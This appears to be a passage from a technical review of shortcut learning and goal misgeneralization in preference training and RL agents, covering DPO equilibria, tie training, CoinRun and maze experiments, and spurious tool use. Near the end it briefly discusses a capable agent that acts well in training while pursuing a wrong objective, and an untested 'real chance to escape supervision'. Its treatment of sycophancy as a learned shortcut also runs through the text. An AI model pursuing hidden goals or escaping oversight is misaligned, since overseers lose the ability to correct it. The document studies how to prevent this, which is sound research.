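$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

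The vector $\mu$ records how much more of each feature the chosen responses have on average, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how these differences vary together.

Take one intended feature $c$ (accuracy) and one shortcut $s$ (agreement with the user). Suppose that in every pair one response is more accurate and one agrees more, so each difference is $+1$ or $-1$. With $\rho = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_c\,\Delta\phi_s]$, the weight on the shortcut becomes

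$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\left[\underbrace{\frac{\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{mean difference}} - \underbrace{\frac{\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{correlation}}\right]$$

and swapping $c$ and $s$ gives the weight on accuracy. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$:

| Accurate response chosen | Agreeing response chosen | Accurate response is also the agreeing one | Weight on accuracy | Weight on agreement |
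|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 55% | 75% | 0.40 | 0 |

When accuracy and agreement are unrelated, only the mean difference matters. Raters choose the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time, so agreement gets as much weight as accuracy. A correlation between the two can also produce a shortcut by itself. If agreeing responses are usually accurate but raters choose them only half the time, the model learns to penalize agreement.

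The paper's main theorem states that the shortcut "generically" gets a nonzero weight if it has a mean difference or a correlation with the intended features. The exception is exact cancellation, as in the last row of the table. There, raters choose the accurate response 60 per cent of the time whether or not it agrees with the user, and the weight on agreement is zero.

This exception is less unusual than "generically" suggests. The two terms cancel whenever raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based only on intended features that the trained model also represents. The shortcut gets weight when it helps predict choices beyond what those features explain. This may happen because raters like agreement, or because agreeing answers are better in some way that the model's measure of accuracy misses. In the paper's neural network experiment, labels depend on a hidden quality, and the intended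 features and the shortcut are both noisy signs of it, so using the shortcut improves predictions in training.

Even when the terms eventually cancel, agreement gains weight early in training because the first update follows $\mu$ alone. A developer who stops early could therefore get a model that favours agreement.

### Why more of the same data does not help

The equilibrium depends only on averages over the training distribution, so adding more pairs from that distribution reduces the random error in estimating them but does not shift the equilibrium. In the example where agreement and accuracy both have a weight of 0.27, a million pairs would give the same result as a thousand, with less random error.

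*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* accordingly divides the loss in performance after release into two parts. The estimation error shrinks roughly with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The other part comes from the change in data after release and stays the same however large $n$ is. If intended features behave as before, the DPO objective changes by approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{\text{new}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}\big)$$

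A learned shortcut is therefore harmless as long as its average advantage stays the same. In the example with equal weights of 0.27, the better response leads by 0.11 on average in training. This average lead falls to zero if agreement starts to favour the worse response as often as it used to favour the better one.

The neural network test fits this account. The network's accuracy on pairs with the reversed correlation stayed at about 25 per cent across training sets of 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

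### Tie training

The paper's remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut. A coin flip decides which response counts as chosen. The DPO loss stays the same.

Suppose a model scores the agreeing response in a tie 2 points higher than the other response. Its loss is 0.13 if the coin favours the agreeing response and 2.13 if it favours the other, for an average of 1.13. A model that scores both equally has a loss of 0.69 either way, so training on many ties pushes the difference in scores towards zero. This push stops at zero, whereas too much weight on counterexamples can teach a model the opposite shortcut.

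If a share $\alpha$ of the training data consists of ordinary pairs and the rest of ties, the equilibrium becomes

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\big(\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big)^{-1}\mu$$

The ties add nothing to $\mu$, because their random labels cancel out. Since the two responses in a tie have the same intended features, $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is nonzero only for the shortcut. In the example with equal weights, making 30 per cent of the data ties lowers the weight on agreement from 0.27 to 0.17 and raises the weight on accuracy from 0.27 to 0.32. If the responses in each tie differ twice as much in agreement, the weight on agreement falls to 0.08.

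These results rest on three assumptions:

- **A log-linear policy.** Training can reweight features but not create new ones or change how the model represents them.
- **Small margins.** The straight-line approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by up to 0.12 for margins up to 2.
- **Real ties.** The two responses must be equal, or nearly equal, in every intended feature.

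The proof that ties reduce the shortcut's weight also requires a regularity condition. In linear simulations, near-ties still reduced that weight when the responses varied far less in the intended features than in the shortcut.

### Choosing between hotels

The paper tested tie training on a language model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with artificial hotel recommendations. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant attributes, such as the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, almost perfectly followed hotel quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The ties were pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality, and they made up 30 per cent of the data. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best irrelevant attributes and the other the worst, assigned at random. In the other ties, these attributes still followed the small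 difference in quality. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| With other ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |

Adding informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on the original one. The extra data alone can't explain this, because adding the same number of less informative ties raised accuracy by only 12.7 points. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10 per cent of the data, and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

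Reduced reliance on the shortcut doesn't fully explain the results. The model trained on informative ties did worse with the correlation removed than with it reversed, whereas a model that merely relied less on the shortcut should do at least as well. The task is also artificial, and the people who made the ties knew exactly which attributes were irrelevant.

### Selecting the most useful ties

Ties take effort to make and time to train on, and some barely change the model. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to rank a pool of candidate ties, and retrain with only the highest-ranked ones.

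Their more precise ranking estimates each tie's influence. Reliance on the shortcut, $E$, is the average squared contribution of the shortcut features to the model's margins. For a log-linear policy trained on $N$ pairs, adding tie $j$ with a small weight reduces $E$ in proportion to

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\ K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's margin between the two responses and $d_j$ is their difference in shortcut features. The matrix $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the shortcut's weights. The margin determines how strongly a tie acts on those weights, and the last factor determines whether the tie reduces reliance on the shortcut. A few ties increase it. In a linear simulation, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8 per cent of ties.

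Computing influence in a language model requires gradients for every tie and an approximation to $K_s$. The ranking that needs less compute uses only the size of the margin, $|m_j|, which takes one pass through the model for each response. Moya and colleagues prove that, for small tie weights, this is on average the best ranking based on margins alone if the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data.

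They tested both rankings on a new version of the hotel task and on an emoji task. The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with small blue diamonds inserted so that the safe response nearly always had more of them. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed, in per cent:

| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
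|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, hotels | 27.2 | 62.6 | about 82 |
| Qwen3 4B, emojis | 63.4 | 71.1 | about 80 |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5 per cent for Llama and 12.7 per cent for Qwen. Ranking by margin did about as well as ranking by influence on the hotel task with Llama, and better on the emoji task, so the extra computation for influence brought little benefit. The Qwen results come from a single run.

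To check that the models had not learned the opposite shortcut, Moya and colleagues also tested them with the irrelevant attributes randomized. With 500 ties chosen by margin, Llama reached 92.9 per cent on the random hotel test and 92.1 per cent on the reversed one, so it had nearly stopped using those attributes in either direction.

Retraining from the original model usually worked better than continuing to train the one that had already learned the shortcut, and continuing did better only when there were few ties. With all 2,000 ties, the hotel model reached 95.3 per cent when retrained from the start and 80.2 per cent when training continued. The continued model also remained more sensitive to the irrelevant attributes than it had been before any tie training.

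Ranking by margin could select the wrong pairs on natural data. In these experiments, every tie was real by construction. If a natural pool includes pairs in which one response is better, a large margin may mean that the model has correctly noticed the difference. Selecting by margin would then favour the pairs that do not belong in the pool, much as a search for a model's errors also picks up mislabelled examples.

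### Where ties could come from

Moya and colleagues create ties by changing a shortcut, so they assume it is already known. A discovered split can reveal the shortcut. If the split separates out pairs in which the shorter response won, a developer can take chosen responses, write longer or shorter versions with the same content, and ask people to confirm that the versions are equally good. But changing the feature may also change the quality. For example, an edit that changes how much a response agrees with the user can easily change its accuracy as well.

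Developers could also collect ties without first finding a split. If raters are allowed to answer "equally good", some ordinary comparisons will produce ties, as 18 of Min and colleagues' 100 random pairs did. Such pairs differ in many ways, so training on them can reduce reliance on shortcuts that nobody has identified. Developers could also create ties by having a language model rewrite responses in varied ways without changing their quality. Both kinds of tie can reduce reliance only on features that differ between the paired responses.

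Another existing method, RRM, can be used without knowing what the shortcut is. It pairs two responses written for other prompts and treats them as a tie for the current prompt. Moya and colleagues say their theory does not cover these pairs, because the responses generally differ in intended features too.

Tie training is a remedy for goal misgeneralization, but it cannot correct a reward that is wrong because the raters are biased. If raters overvalue length, then when they call two responses of different lengths equal, the longer one is probably slightly worse. Labeling such pairs at random teaches the model to score the two responses equally, and so to overvalue length as much as the raters do.

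Ties do not apply directly to demonstrations. A developer would have to reweight those, write new ones or use a method such as GRASP.

### What retraining can cost

A model that stops using a shortcut can lose accuracy where the shortcut still works. With all 2,000 ties, Moya and colleagues' Llama model fell from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent on emoji pairs that resembled the training data, but accuracy on hotels hardly changed. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, last-layer retraining also left average accuracy about the same, whereas training whole networks on subsets lowered it because this discarded so much data. Whether a loss of a few points is acceptable depends on how likely the correlation is to change after release and how bad the resulting mistakes would be.

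Overfitting is a greater risk when counterexamples are rare. If 50 counterexamples in a 1,000-pair dataset receive half the total weight, each counts ten times as much as it would in ordinary training. A large model can memorize them, so the early stopping and weight penalties that group DRO needed are important here too. Retraining only the last layer also reduces the risk.

Some counterexamples should also be held out of training as a test, but a handful is too few to measure success. If the retrained model gets 7 of 10 held-out counterexamples right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 35 and 93 per cent. This is another reason to write new counterexamples once the shortcut is known.

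Finally, when retraining removes one shortcut, the model can come to rely more on another. Add response length to the earlier example, and suppose that raters choose the accurate response 60 per cent of the time, and do the same for the agreeing response and the longer one. Suppose also that any two of these features favour the same response in 75 per cent of pairs. The equilibrium equation then gives each feature a weight of 0.20. Enough ties that vary only agreement would bring its weight down to nearly zero, but the weight on length would rise to 0.27, because the model would use length to predict choices it used to predict from agreement. A developer who tested only for sycophancy would miss this. Repeating the search on the retrained model could reveal the new shortcut, and ties that vary both agreement and length would reduce the weight on both.

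## Evidence from agents that learned the wrong goal

Most of the results so far measure how accurately a model classifies or ranks examples. Direct evidence on preventing goal misgeneralization comes mainly from small agents in video games and mazes. None of those experiments used XRM, EIIL or another method for splitting a fixed dataset, but some test the idea behind such methods, which is to give more weight to the rare situations where a shortcut fails.

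### CoinRun and the effect of a few moved coins

Langosco and colleagues trained the coin-ignoring agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, which suggests that it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall".

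They then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Changing 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and changing more reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level, the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

So a small percentage of counterexamples can be enough, but 2 per cent can still be a large number. In a later replication with 100,000 training levels, it would be 2,000. Each counterexample also matters in CoinRun because an agent that misses the coin gets no reward. In a similar maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

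### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many counterexamples ordinary training needs. They built three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the shortcut goal call for different behaviour:

| Game | Intended goal | Shortcut goal | Share of such levels that ordinary training needed |
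|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with expected return $V$, it is

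$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, so its average return is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may stop at this agent. But if an adversary chooses only levels where the cheese is away from the corner, the agent's regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

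This resembles group DRO, but with regret in place of loss. The difference matters when some levels are impossible. If walls enclose the cheese in a maze, no agent can reach it, so the agent's return is low but its regret is zero, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze.

Real training can only approximate the adversary. One method, PLR⊥, samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. Like JTT, it emphasizes situations in which the agent does badly, and it doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods produced the intended goal when the cheese had moved in only 1 per cent of levels, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. This is the clearest evidence that finding and emphasizing unlabelled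 counterexamples can prevent a wrong goal, although it comes only from simple mazes.

The results depend on how well the method estimates regret. When a program solved every maze to find the best possible return, ACCEL worked in all three games, even when only 0.001 per cent of levels separated the goals. The more practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in each level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely scored well by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so the method underestimated its regret there. The same problem would arise for a language model, because nobody can calculate the best possible score for an answer to an open question.

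If no training level separates the goals, PLR⊥ cannot find one. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random changes could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. For a language model, the equivalent would be to rewrite prompts and have people fact-check the new answers.

### Learning several goals that fit the same data

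When the training data fit two goals equally well, a developer can also learn both and then find out which one is intended. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this for classifiers. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output heads $f_i$ by minimizing

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

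The first term makes every head fit the labelled training data. The second is computed on unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be deployed, and it is zero when the heads' predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ are statistically independent there. Rewarding disagreement would work less well, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to a background detector still uses only the background. The third term stops a head from giving every example the same label. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right.

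Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples in the training set. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary ensemble of two models. When given four labelled images from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods given 128.

However, the unlabelled images did include birds on unusual backgrounds, so DivDis still needs counterexamples, but almost none of them need labels. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right in half of the unlabelled examples, while a similar method, D-BAT, worked best when it was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix differed from these values. The unlabelled Waterbirds images pair birds and backgrounds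 evenly, which is the best case for DivDis. Using the second-best network instead of the best one lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Learning more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful gain, which is discouraging for preference data because it may contain several shortcuts.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies a related method, HyRe, to a reward model with 100 heads trained on the same preference pairs. HyRe weights each head in proportion to $e^{-L_k}$, where $L_k$ is the head's total loss on a few newly labelled pairs. If the loss counts errors, a head with one fewer error gets about 2.7 times the weight. Adapting the heads to harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 50.9 to 57.7 per cent, while full fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73.3 per cent. HyRe doesn't train the heads to differ, so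 if they have all learned the same shortcut, reweighting won't remove it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to an agent. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. After training with the coin always on the right, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and received no reward. ACE compared images from these levels with the training images and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person could look at one typical image for each function and choose the right one. That agent then trained on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward. The table shows how often each agent reached the coin in 50,000 test levels:

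| Agent | Coin reached |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The first row is high because the coin often lies on the agent's way. A single choice by a person raised the rate by 12.6 points over the standard agent. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the last agent had trained on levels like the test levels and the standard agent had not. Practice probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since in one level the ACE agent went back for the coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. But the paper has no control for practice, and other researchers can't easily check the result because the algorithm is proprietary.

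### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters can also supply the missing information when they compare two examples. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in training, such as red for picking up and blue for placing, so colour predicted every preference as well as size did. The researchers swapped the colours at test time.

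Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and another network turns the robot's recorded movements into a vector $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

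Training requires $\phi_\parallel$ alone to predict the preference. The stricter version also penalizes any difference in reward that comes from $\phi_\perp$. $\phi_\perp$ can still encode colour, but colour can no longer help decide which of the two recordings is better.

The table shows how often the reward models ranked pairs correctly after the colours were swapped, in per cent:

| Method | Picking up | Placing |
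|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, trained on one task | 54 | 83 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on both tasks | 60 | 82 |
| Reasons as an additional training target | 62 | 80 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82 | 94 |

Accuracy on picking up was still 78 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Robot policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often with swapped colours than those trained on the other reward models. With four training tasks, however, ReCouPLe was less accurate on pulling than an ordinary reward model trained on the same tasks (86 against 91 per cent).

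This approach is attractive because raters only have to name what they want, so nobody needs to suspect the shortcut. But Hwang and colleagues generated both the preferences and the reasons by computer, so every reason was true. A person who prefers an answer because it is long may sincerely say that it is more accurate, and the method would then associate "accurate" with length.

### Language-model agents

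A limited search of research papers found no test of environment inference on a language-model agent, though one may exist. The nearest match, *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025), infers environments for the trajectories of dynamical systems, which have no goals.

Language-model agents do learn shortcuts, however. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a line that looks like an entry in a web index. When they added this cue to school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 84.4 per cent without the cue to 83.0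 with it. A split based on wrong answers would therefore miss most of these needless searches.

The agent also kept using the shortcut despite many counterexamples. Yang and colleagues varied how often a different cue appeared with factual questions. When a fifth of the examples with the cue were mathematics problems, the cue still raised the search rate on difficult mathematics by 11.7 points. The effect disappeared when the share was 30 per cent, but the exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels produced a large improvement. The reward probably explains part of this difference. A needless search doesn't reduce the agent's reward if the final answer is right, so a counterexample gives it little incentive to change.

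Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary call. The cue then had almost no effect, and accuracy did not fall. This works when a judge can assess each step separately. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that the evidence for rewarding intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and doesn't show that such rewards can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

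### Whether classifier results carry over to goals

The main reason to expect classifier results to apply to agents is that agents learn goals from the same kind of correlation. In CoinRun, going right earned reward because the coin was always at the right end of the level. In Waterbirds, predicting "waterbird" from a water background lowers the loss because most waterbirds in the training data appear over water. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied training environments might also help agents learn the intended goal. The connection is closer for a language model trained with a reward model, because the reward model is itself a classifier of preference pairs. Removing a shortcut from it removes one source of the wrong goal.

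In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then let the agents choose between other objects. In 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a simple score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences. Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, which agrees with earlier work on image networks. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 per cent of the time. The easiest feature to learn evidently depends on the setup, which is a problem for any method that assumes the easier feature is the shortcut.

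A split could also be less useful for agents than for classifiers. A classifier's training images stay the same whatever it predicts, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next, so a split made at the start of training can go out of date. An agent that never tries the intended behaviour may not generate the evidence that its goal is wrong, as in ACCEL's failure in Keys and Chests. The wrong goal may also come from an earlier stage of training. Brown and Young's agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second, and searching the second stage's data could not have revealed where that preference came from.

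Training data may lack the situations that matter most. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two objectives require the same behaviour throughout training but diverge elsewhere, there is a capable agent that performs perfectly in training and pursues the wrong objective. The proof doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce this agent. For an assistant, the missing situations could be ones that developers can't safely create, such as a real chance to escape supervision. Minimax regret training can't help with these unless it simulates those situations convincingly enough.

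Finally, a capable model may represent both goals and follow each in different circumstances. There is little direct evidence for this, but some results from the game experiments suggest it. The CoinRun agent consisted of an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, while the actor ran straight through the wall when it could, so the two parts had learned different shortcuts. In Cheese in the Corner, some agents found the cheese in certain positions and missed it in others. A language model retrained on counterexamples could similarly learn to correct users on prompts that resemble those counterexamples and keep agreeing with them on other prompts. Reversed test data from the same source, as in the hotel experiment, would not expose this, so developers would also need to test the model on very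 different tasks.
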